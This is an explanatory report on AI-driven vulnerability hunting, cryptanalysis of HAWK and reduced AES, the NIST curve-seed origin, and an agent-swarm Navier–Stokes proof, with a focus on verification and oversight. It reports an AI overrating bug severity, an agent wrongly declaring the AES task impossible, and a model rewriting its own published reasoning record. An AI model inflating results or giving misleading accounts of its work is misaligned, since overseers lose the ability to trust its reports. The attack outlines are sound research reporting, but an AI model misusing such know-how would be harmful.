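A confirmed bug may still be trivial, so Anthropic hired security contractors to check the model's severity ratings. The contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%.

Later reviews were less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, covers 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, judged 90.6% of them real but only 62.4% high or critical. Exact agreement on severity was therefore at most 62.4% in this group, clearly below the earlier 89%. The 98% figure isn't necessarily wrong, because most of the downgraded findings may have dropped by only one level.

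The developers who maintain the affected software gave even lower severity ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%.

By November, reviewers had judged 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they examined to be valid. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if someone else had already reported the bug or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. Reviewers gave priority to findings rated high or critical, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without outside review, and knew of 629 patches. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace. The number of candidates had grown by nearly 12,000 since Garrity's count about two months earlier.

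Outsiders can't yet check most of these figures, because Anthropic withholds the details of unpatched flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this a big problem. Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the text. Once the company releases the text, anyone can recompute the code to confirm that the text hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the finding is correct, and Carlini and colleagues note that a hashed file could even be empty.

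### Whether small models can find the same bugs

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. Fort gave eight smaller models the faulty FreeBSD function and some context, and all eight found the bug. Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD bug, though that model was small and cheap.

An obvious objection is that Fort had already done the hard part by choosing the code. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compares the models' task to looking for a needle in a single straw instead of a haystack. Fort also tested six of the models three times each on the repaired FreeBSD function, and they reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. If that rate held for all code and one function in 1,000 had a real flaw, a scan of 1,000 functions would produce about 667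 alarms, of which one would be right. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function closely resembles the faulty one, but it would have to be far lower for the output to be usable without filtering.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the reply. The company, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the entire file containing each bug and had each model try eight times per file. None of the 80 attempts fully explained the bug correctly. When the models received only the relevant function, three of the five identified the FreeBSD bug every time, and Claude Opus 4.6 fully explained the OpenBSD bug in one of eight attempts.

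However, eight attempts are few compared with Anthropic's campaigns. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all eight about 66% of the time. Semgrep's test therefore shows that these models were unreliable on whole files, but a large search with them might still succeed.

AISLE then ran a large search, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A simple program had GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, examine about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. The model wrote a briefing on each file, looked for bugs and reviewed its own findings over several rounds, without running any of the code. Hundreds of possible bugs remained. Fort's team examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE spent less than $100 in total on model calls for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and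 all the related tests.

So a cheap model can compensate for weak judgment by reading all the code, as long as its findings are then sorted. Anthropic's system narrows the search before the agents read the code, while AISLE's program ranks the model's findings afterwards. In both systems, deciding what deserves attention is a large part of the search.

The choice of model still matters for difficult bugs. Fort's program found the FreeBSD bug in most tests on the file that contains it. Fort does not report that it found the OpenBSD bug, and expects it to miss many of the more complex bugs AISLE has found. In Cloudflare's system, other leading models found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but tended to stop before proving that an attacker could use them, which leaves much of the work to a reviewer.

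### What the next run will find

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found that bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues stress that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Anyone looking for the bug would have had to budget for the whole campaign.

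Even a repeat of the campaign might miss the bug. If five of the runs started on the right file and each had a 20% chance of finding the bug, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so an identical campaign would miss it about a third of the time. The other 995 runs would hardly change this, since they would start on other files.

A new model can also show that an earlier search was a poor guide to how many bugs were left. According to Anthropic's May update, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities as a result of testing Mythos Preview on Firefox 150. Mozilla's earlier search of Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6 had found less than a tenth as many.

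The same caution applies when a search finds almost nothing. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, reports that Mythos Preview found one vulnerability in it. According to Garrity, Mythos Preview had reported five, but three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. Five reports are too few to establish an error rate, but false alarms should make up a larger share of reports on heavily tested code, where few real flaws remain. Curl still had other vulnerabilities, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos search led to fixes for 18 more, all of low or medium severity.

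One reason for such misses is that agents don't examine all the code. Cloudflare estimates that a single agent session can usefully examine perhaps 0.1% of a 100,000-line project. If each session examined a random 0.1%, 1,000 sessions would still leave about 37% of the code unexamined. Assigning agents to different files reduces the overlap between sessions, but an agent can still read a faulty function and miss the fault.

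Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws and an independent search finds 30, including 10 that the first also found. The second search found a quarter of the first search's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws, there are about 120, of which about 60 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to catch the same easy flaws and miss the same subtle ones, because that increases the overlap.

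## AI attacks on HAWK and reduced AES, and the origin of the NIST curve seeds

Most of the software bugs Claude Mythos Preview found were mistakes in code, and a crash could often confirm them. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks by the same model on cryptographic algorithms themselves. In October an internal Anthropic model worked out where some unexplained numbers in an older standard came from.

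Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the two attacks each cost roughly $100,000 to develop but took very different amounts of time to check. Anyone can confirm the attack on the signature scheme HAWK by running it for a few hours, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the attack on a weakened form of the cipher AES.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

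HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets the owner of a secret key sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Its designers built it to withstand attacks by quantum computers and entered it in a competition at NIST, the US standards agency. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years, but nobody had deployed it.

HAWK's secret key is a matrix B, and its public key Q gives the lengths of B's columns and the angles between them. In a toy version where the columns are (2, 1) and (1, 1), Q holds three products: 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and 1·1 + 1·1 = 2. An attacker who sees only 5, 3 and 2 can quickly find the two columns, or an equally good pair such as (1, 2) and (1, 1). HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, poses the same kind of problem in 1,024 dimensions.

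Attackers try to break HAWK by looking for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The number of steps depends mainly on the dimension d in which they have to find a shortest vector, and a common estimate is 2^(0.292d). Van Gent and Pulles (2025), in the paper *HAWK*, showed that an attacker who knew a nontrivial symmetry of the lattice could halve the number of bits of security, but they left open whether an attacker could find one.

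Mythos Preview found a way. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used one particular symmetry of the underlying numbers, complex conjugation, according to Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. The new attack uses a different operation, τ, which flips the sign of every odd-numbered coefficient in the key's entries. For HAWK-n, where n is 256, 512 or 1,024, it has three steps:

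1. From the public key alone, compute a lattice of dimension n that contains V = B⁻¹τ(B), a matrix that relates the secret key to its flipped copy. V is one of the shortest vectors in this lattice.
2. Find the shortest vectors, which requires solving shortest-vector problems in dimension n/2 + 1 at most.
3. Pick out V with a simple parity test and use it to compute a key that signs as well as the original.

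For HAWK-256, a weakened version that the designers offered as a challenge, d falls from 211 to 129. This reduces the estimate above from 2^62 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 17 million. (Anthropic's post gives the earlier number of steps as 2^64.) For the full-size versions, Straznickas and Weis use a more detailed model, in which breaking HAWK-512 used to take 2^150 operations and now takes at most 2^108. The figure for HAWK-1024 drops from 2^288 to 2^182. Both remain impractical to attack, but restoring the original security would mean doubling the key size, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

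Several agents worked on the problem at once, with access to published papers and mathematical software. The human operator knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised the agents on how to keep track of ideas and which software to use. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. One agent investigated the key idea and rejected it as infeasible. A second agent found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

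An agent that judges ideas acts as the verifier in a search, and the first agent wrongly rejected a good idea. If agents wrongly reject a good idea half the time and judge independently, two agents will both reject it a quarter of the time. But agents that share messages aren't independent, and a confident rejection could have discouraged the second agent from pursuing the idea. Anthropic's post links to a chain of thought for the AES attack but not for this one, so readers can't see why the first agent gave up or what changed its mind.

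Human specialists were close to a similar result. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK* presented an attack weaker than Mythos Preview's and mentioned a third attack about as strong as theirs. For HAWK-512, the best earlier method with a proof needed d = 513, Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack needs 385, and Mythos Preview's needs 257. Mureau and Pellet-Mary found it striking that all three new attacks lead to lattices of nearly the same shape.

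In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) also describes the attack as a more thorough use of well-known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics. Yet NIST's review had recently concluded that existing techniques did not appear to apply to the number systems HAWK uses, so it would not have led anyone to expect the attack.

### What running the attack confirms

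Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys behind two HAWK-256 public keys, and every attempt succeeded. Each recovery took a few hours on a server with 96 processor cores, which would cost tens of dollars to rent for that long. Anyone can verify a recovered key by multiplying it out to see that it matches the public key, or by using it to sign a message and having HAWK's own software check the signature.

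A successful run of the released program shows that the central idea is right, but it does not confirm the claims about larger keys. Nobody has run the attack on HAWK-512, and the program differs from the procedure in the paper's main theorem. It replaces the proven solvers with faster ones that usually work, and takes two shortcuts in the third step. Someone still has to read the proof to accept the theorem, and the cost model to accept the figure of 2^108.

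That figure may even be too high. It allows for about four million shortest-vector computations, the most the proof could require, whereas a heuristic estimate in the same paper puts the total work near 2^81. The paper also comes with a script that checks several of its lemmas exactly on small random keys. This would catch many algebraic mistakes but doesn't prove the lemmas in general.

Outsiders accepted the result quickly. The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed it within about five hours of its appearance on NIST's public mailing list. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication, as *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) also records. But the team had received the attack in June and so had weeks to check it.

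Running the code also can't show whether the attack extends beyond HAWK or which of its ideas are new. *Beyond LWE* (2026) explains that the attack exploits HAWK's extra algebraic structure without solving the general lattice problem behind the scheme, and that the related scheme Falcon is unaffected. Straznickas and Weis had help from the HAWK team in crediting earlier work properly, which they say is harder when an AI has contributed the ideas.

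### Seven-round AES

AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. It repeats a scrambling operation called a round, and AES-128 has ten rounds. Cryptographers regularly study versions with fewer rounds to estimate how secure the full cipher is. Mythos Preview's attack works on a seven-round version of AES-128.

Nobody could carry out the attack. The attacker would first have to get 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted under the secret key, and Green puts the computation at 2^89 operations. A million machines, each performing a billion operations a second, would take about 20,000 years to do the computation and, at the same rate, over a billion years to produce the encryptions.

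The method is called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker computes forwards from the input and backwards from the output, stores intermediate results in a huge table, and looks for a match. The best earlier attack, from 2013, had to try all 256 possible values of an unknown byte, with a separate lookup for each. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker no longer has to guess the byte. The model called this the Möbius Bridge.

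A much simpler fingerprint illustrates the idea. Suppose someone adds the same unknown number to every entry in the list 3, 7, 12. To look up the result in a table of lists, we would have to try every number they might have added. But the gaps between the entries are still 4 and 5, so we need only one lookup in a table of gaps.

The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, so the model added other optimisations. The finished attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how one measures the running time.

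In the first runs, Claude insisted that improving on existing attacks was impossible, and wrote in one message that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to assume the task is impossible and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its scaffold to tell agents to look for genuinely new ideas, and kept finding them for six rounds.

When the researcher moved Claude on to seven rounds, it worked for three days and wrote several hundred million tokens. In that time it received only three substantive prompts, which told it to aim higher and not to change targets but contained no cryptography. The key idea came at the end of those three days, and the final attack took a few more days. By then Claude had written a billion tokens.

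*Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026) suggests that the models didn't believe they could succeed and gave up early. As with AlphaEvolve's Nikodym sets, the first runs were a poor guide to what later runs would find. Here, the agents' explanation for their failure also made the wrong conclusion more convincing.

Checking took much longer, at several hundred hours. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) names the two researchers who did it as Nasr and Carlini, who had also run the C compiler project. At an assumed $200 an hour, 400 hours would cost $80,000, not much less than the discovery. The two researchers aren't experts in cryptography, and their hours included learning the subject and writing the paper, so specialists might have needed far less time.

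People can test parts of such an attack by computer. For example, a program can confirm that a fingerprint stays the same for all 256 values of a byte, and Claude ran experiments on its key idea. But the claimed speedup depends on correctly counting the operations in the full attack, which is far too large to run. If the count leaves out a step that takes many operations, no crash or wrong key will reveal the mistake. Green therefore thinks it is unclear how much of the speedup is real.

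Even if the count is right, the result is modest. A message to the Cryptography mailing list, *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, accepts that the attack is real but argues that nobody could have published it if a human had found it. Green describes it more favorably, as a small but interesting advance in technique.

### The published chain of thought

Anthropic released a chain of thought from the session in which the Möbius Bridge first appeared. According to the company's post, the agent first reviews earlier agents' findings and reads critiques of their work. It proposes and rejects several mathematical transformations before reaching the key idea. It then tests the idea mathematically and by computer, and writes a report for later agents.

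This outline shows that the discovery was partly a search through ideas, in which the agent used arguments and small experiments to decide what to keep. The agent also built on earlier sessions, and its success may have depended on what they had ruled out. Someone who reads only this session can judge that only from its references to the earlier ones.

However, Anthropic (2026) explains in the document's preface that Mythos Preview rewrote the session for clarity. The rewrite keeps every action but summarises the programs and their outputs, and humans edited only the abstract. The rewritten version is probably better than the original for understanding the idea, but it is a poor source for studying how the model reasons. It could make a lucky guess look like a deduction, and readers have no original to compare it with.

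The record also covers only one of many sessions. Other sessions extended and checked the idea, and some of the optimisations in the final attack came later, so Nasr and Carlini could not have verified the attack from this record alone. At the reading speed assumed earlier for the C compiler, reading the project's billion tokens would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

Anthropic chose this session because it contained the discovery, so an overseer can't tell from it how many sessions led nowhere or how often an agent became convinced of an idea that later proved wrong. An overseer would need both figures to estimate how often such a search succeeds and how far to trust the next result an agent declares correct.

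### Where the curve seeds came from

The October result concerns elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the web. It uses equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where only the remainders after division by a large prime are kept. NIST published a set of standard curves in 2000. The value of b in each came from hashing (scrambling in a way that nobody can practically reverse) a 20-byte string called a seed.

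The US National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. It could not have chosen b directly, but in theory it could have tried seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier explanation, that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had produced the seeds by hashing a joke phrase such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas later tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, invited password crackers to join the search. The post listed many variations to try, such as ending the phrase with a full stop or a new line and adding a counter after it in decimal or binary.

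This search had an almost perfect verifier, because a wrong phrase has practically no chance of producing the right 20 bytes. The search failed because the seeds never came from a phrase. Valsorda had warned that some details of the story might be wrong, but searching through phrases could not reveal this error.

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the phrase, and that Claude had the answer in under 30 minutes. The omission may have helped by keeping Claude from a fruitless search, but only comparing runs with and without the phrase could show this.

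Claude hypothesised that the seeds came from drand48, a standard random number generator on Unix systems. At each step, the generator multiplies a stored 48-bit number by one constant, adds another, and keeps the last 48 bits, so the same starting value produces the same sequence. Human Coders News' *Claude retrouve l'origine des seeds des courbes NIST utilisées par ECDSA* (2026) reports that Claude recognised the generator from a pattern in the leading bits. Claude then recovered the generator's internal state by lattice reduction, which finds short vectors and is also used in the HAWK attack. The starting values were times, in seconds since the beginning of 1970.

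Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate program in the language Go. The program starts the generator with a given time, takes 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and tests whether each candidate gives a valid curve. It reproduced the seeds of all five curves in the bounty:

| Curve | Starting time (UTC) | Position of the seed | Valid seeds passed over |
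|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 18 May 1997, 14:45:34 | 139th | 0 |
| P-521 | 8 August 1997, 01:12:04 | 1,136th | 0 |
| P-256 | 16 August 1997, 01:52:34 | 1,842nd | 1 |
| P-384 | 30 August 1997, 14:50:08 | 2,688th | 0 |
| P-224 | 3 April 1998, 12:52:07 | 7,026th | 3 |

Once somebody suspects this generator, brute force is enough to check. There are about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Trying the first 7,026 candidates for each second takes about nine trillion steps of the generator, or two and a half hours at a billion steps a second. That makes about 2^39 candidates, out of 2^160 possible 20-byte strings. The chance that any of them would match an unrelated seed is about 2^−121, so the five matches are not a coincidence.

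The program finds about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, even after Valsorda added a rule about curve size that the standard doesn't mention. The difference is still unexplained, though Valsorda suggests that a bug in the original software may have rejected half of the valid seeds.

Valsorda also calculated how much choice the NSA would have had if it had skipped those seeds on purpose. Picking any second in those two years and any of the first 16 valid candidates would have given it about a billion (2^30) options. The most detailed published scenario for planting a weak curve assumed 2^70, about a trillion times as many. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, the mathematical consultant John Cook (2026) considers the curves cleared. Valsorda now recommends them over their main rival.

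### What the checkers relied on

All three discoveries combined reasoning with enumeration, but the people who checked them relied on different things.

| Result | Reasoning | Enumeration | Basis for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Choosing the symmetry τ and building a smaller lattice from it | A computer search for short vectors in that lattice | Recovered keys for HAWK-256; the proof and cost model for larger keys |
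| Seven-round AES | Designing a fingerprint that doesn't depend on one unknown byte | Agents proposing and rejecting transformations | The written argument, with experiments on parts of it |
| Curve seeds | Recognising a standard generator from a pattern in its output | Running through candidates from each starting time | An independent program that reproduces the seeds |

The columns overlap. Cook argues that the search for the curve seeds was largely brute force, and that even thinking up possibilities to check was a kind of brute force "at a higher level of abstraction". An overseer can still repeat the seed search exactly, by listing every second in 1997 and rerunning it. Nobody can list all the ideas an agent might have had, so a second attempt to find the AES attack might take a week or never succeed.

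Green expects checking to be the bottleneck for results like the AES attack, even where a formal proof is possible, because experts still have to check the theorem's wording. Anthropic now spends most of its time in this area on verification, and finds an attack much easier to trust when it can be run.

One of these later attacks is on LEA, a cipher for small devices. Mythos Preview can break 13 of LEA's 24 rounds with fewer than 2^30 encrypted messages, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The researchers can confirm that the new attack works by choosing a random key and checking whether it is recovered. But they are still working out exactly how much data the attack needs, how it extends to 14 rounds and how much harder some keys are to recover than others.

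## The Navier–Stokes proof found by ten thousand agents

The attack on seven-round AES took two people several hundred hours to check, but they could read all of it. Some proofs are too long for anyone to read, and mathematicians argued over whether to accept them long before AI agents produced any.

### Proofs too long to read

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer ruled out all of these arrangements in just over 1,000 hours. People could read the argument that tied the cases together but could not work through all the cases by hand.

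In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it step by step and see that it is right. Nobody could do that with this proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that the computer and its program had worked, much as a physicist relies on instruments. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof. He thought only the method of checking had changed.

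The practical worry was that a programming error could go unnoticed. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof of the four-colour theorem, including its computations, that the proof checker Coq could verify. People then had to trust a small, widely used checker instead of a program written for one theorem, but the cases were still as hard to survey as before.

A much longer proof followed in 2016. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether you can colour the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. This is possible up to n = 7,824 and impossible from 7,825. A short program can confirm the possible case by checking a list of 7,824 colours, but the impossibility claim covers all 2^7,825 colourings, a number with 2,356 digits.

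The researchers split the problem into about a million parts, and a solver ruled them all out in two days on 800 processor cores. It recorded its steps in an almost 200-terabyte file. Each step adds a condition, and a simple program can confirm that the condition is safe to add. The last step is a contradiction. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the full file. The file shows that the search was complete, but it gives no simple reason why the limit is 7,825.

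### A long search with a short result

A search can also be far longer than this and leave almost nothing to check. The elliptic curve y² = x³ + 17 passes through (−2, 3) and (2, 5), which both have rational coordinates. The line through them meets the curve again at (1/4, 33/8), which is also rational. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all its rational points this way. Most curves have rank 0 or 1.

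The record rank was 28 from 2006 and 29 from 2024. In August 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. Their prompt was relatively simple, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. People have since searched roughly 10^19 curves, by an estimate in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and found three of rank at least 32.

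The page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) gives one of the three, found by Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li. The equation and its 32 points take up fewer than 4,000 characters. A program can check the claim without any information about the failed candidates. It puts each point into the equation and then computes a determinant, which is zero if some of the points depend on others. For the earlier record, Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* lists 31 points under the heading "Witness" and gives a determinant of about 5.5 × 10^39.

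The points prove only that the rank is at least 32, and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. The record curves also did little to help anyone anticipate the next ones. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, told Quanta Magazine of half-expecting a new record every week after the first two, as a sign of some unpublished general method, but the records slowed. All the new curves came from a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Li has since found other surfaces that work.

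### What OpenAI's agents proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for an answer to whether their solutions always stay smooth or can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The official problem has four versions, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

| Version | Space | Outside force | Claim |
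|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Flows always stay smooth |
| B | A repeating box | None | Flows always stay smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |
| D | A repeating box | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |

In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved C and D. The 166-page paper, OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a flow that satisfies

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,

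where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f the outside force. The fluid cannot be compressed. It starts from rest and its energy stays bounded, but its top speed becomes infinite at time 1.

The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people who talk about the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without a force. In November, Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster produced a blowup with no force. Lei and Ren (2026) list this among the related results in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*.

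The hard part of the problem with a force is to find a flow that blows up while the force f and all its derivatives stay finite. Without that condition, someone could choose any flow that blows up, compute the left side of the equation and call the result f. For example, a swirl could have radius λ and speed 1/λ, with λ shrinking to zero as time approaches 1. Its speed would become infinite, while its energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, or λ³ × 1/λ² = λ, would shrink to zero. But the force needed to drive this swirl would also become infinite.

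The agents' flow is also a shrinking vortex. If τ is the time left, its core has a radius of about τ^(1/2), a height of about τ^(1/2 − h) and a speed of about τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. The core's energy is then about

τ^(3/2 − h) × τ^(−1 − 2h) = τ^(1/2 − 3h),

which also goes to zero. With h = 0.005, each time τ falls by a factor of a million, the speed rises about 1,070-fold and the core's energy falls about 800-fold.

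Inside the core, the large terms in the equation nearly cancel. They do not in the ring around it, where the vortex joins a calmer outer flow, so the force there would have to be infinite. The proof adds two families of wave-like pulses in this ring. The pulses grow by drawing energy from the surrounding flow, and the momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force. An endless series of smaller corrections removes what remains.

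This flow is a counterexample to the idea that smooth forcing always gives smooth motion. No one can check it the way they would check 32 points on a curve, because it involves infinitely many corrections on ever smaller scales. A reader needs a proof that these corrections add up to something smooth.

### The 88-hour run

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how the agents got there:

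1. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set an internal model to work on all the open ones and a few easier problems. Groups of agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Separate groups received versions A and B of Navier–Stokes and versions C and D.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on one of the easier problems, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They found a blowup with no outside force.
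3. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler result in their prompts. It also switched them to a further trained version of the model when one became available.
4. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used its coding agent Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and passed them on to other groups.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance finished the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. A different and less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

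During the Navier–Stokes work, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. At OpenAI's public prices, that much output would cost $6–10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

This was a search over ideas and partial arguments, with agents reasoning inside each group. People helped guide it by choosing the problems, assigning the versions, deciding that the Euler result made Navier–Stokes the best bet, moving the agents and having the groups' findings merged. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input", but Buckmaster says this turned out to be untrue. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports Bubeck as saying that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. The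 two accounts may be compatible, because the team seems to have contributed little mathematics, but its decisions about where to send 10,000 agents could easily have determined whether they succeeded.

Assigning all four versions was a sensible precaution. The unforced blowup found in November would mean that the groups working on version A were trying to prove a false statement. Their failure in September could not have shown this, since a group can also fail to prove a true one.

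Nobody could read the full record. At the reading speed assumed earlier for the C compiler, its 130 billion tokens would take 6.5 million hours to read, or 3,250 years for someone who reads 2,000 hours a year. Keeping up with the run as it happened would have required about 74,000 people reading without a break for 88 hours.

An overseer could more realistically start with the messages between agents. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens of output for each message, so the messages were probably a small part of the total. If they averaged 300 tokens, which is only a guess, one person would need about 20 years to read them all, so an overseer would still have to rely on other models to read most of them. The messages would also leave out much of the private work in which agents dropped ideas.

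### What Lean establishes

Lean checks the proof however the agents found it, so nobody has to read the record to know that the theorem is true. A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. Unless the kernel has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof of the statement in the file.

A person still has to make sure that the file states the right theorem, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the crucial part of verification left to humans. If the formal statement required the force to be smooth before time 1 but not at time 1, the shrinking swirl described above would satisfy it, and Lean would accept a proof of a worthless theorem. A reader therefore has to find the smoothness condition in the formal text and check its definitions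 of "smooth", "force" and "bounded energy". This is much less work than reading the proof, but it takes someone who knows both Lean and the problem.

*The Positive Defect Problem* (2026), a paper on how to search for an unforced blowup, illustrates why definitions matter. Lean accepts every implication in it, with no gaps, but the paper explains that its Lean library contains no Navier–Stokes object. The theorems are about sequences and functions of real numbers, and only assumptions connect them to the fluid. Someone who knew only that the file had passed Lean could mistake it for a result about fluids.

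A reader must also check the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A single command lists the ones that a theorem relies on. *The Positive Defect Problem* uses the standard three:

- Two statements that imply each other count as equal (propositional extensionality).
- From any non-empty collection, one can pick an element (choice).
- When one groups related objects together, the related objects become equal (quotient soundness).

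If the author has used Lean's placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing step, the list includes an extra axiom. An author could also add an axiom that assumes the hard part, so any unfamiliar entry needs an explanation. OpenAI published its Lean code, so outsiders can run the command.

### The formal proof and the written one

Lean checked the formal proof, not the 166-page paper, which people have to read if they want to learn anything. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a formal proof can be correct even when the written proof it is meant to translate is wrong. In its example, GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used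 the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so. Lean accepted the resulting formal proof, which was correct but left the error in the written one.

They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean proof in OpenAI's work. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution by those of its input, and requires four more derivatives of the input than of the solution. The closest Lean theorems require five more. An estimate involving the pressure also has a different bound in Lean, and the formal proof reaches it by a different argument.

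The first mismatch looks harmless. The lemma needs a sum over two-dimensional frequencies to converge, which happens when the terms shrink faster than the inverse square of the frequency. The terms shrink like the inverse cube in the paper and the inverse fourth power in Lean, so the sum converges in both. The second mismatch is harder to judge because neither bound clearly implies the other. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean file doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

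They also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible piece of mathematical prose. Experts can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as they did here.

### How mathematicians came to understand it

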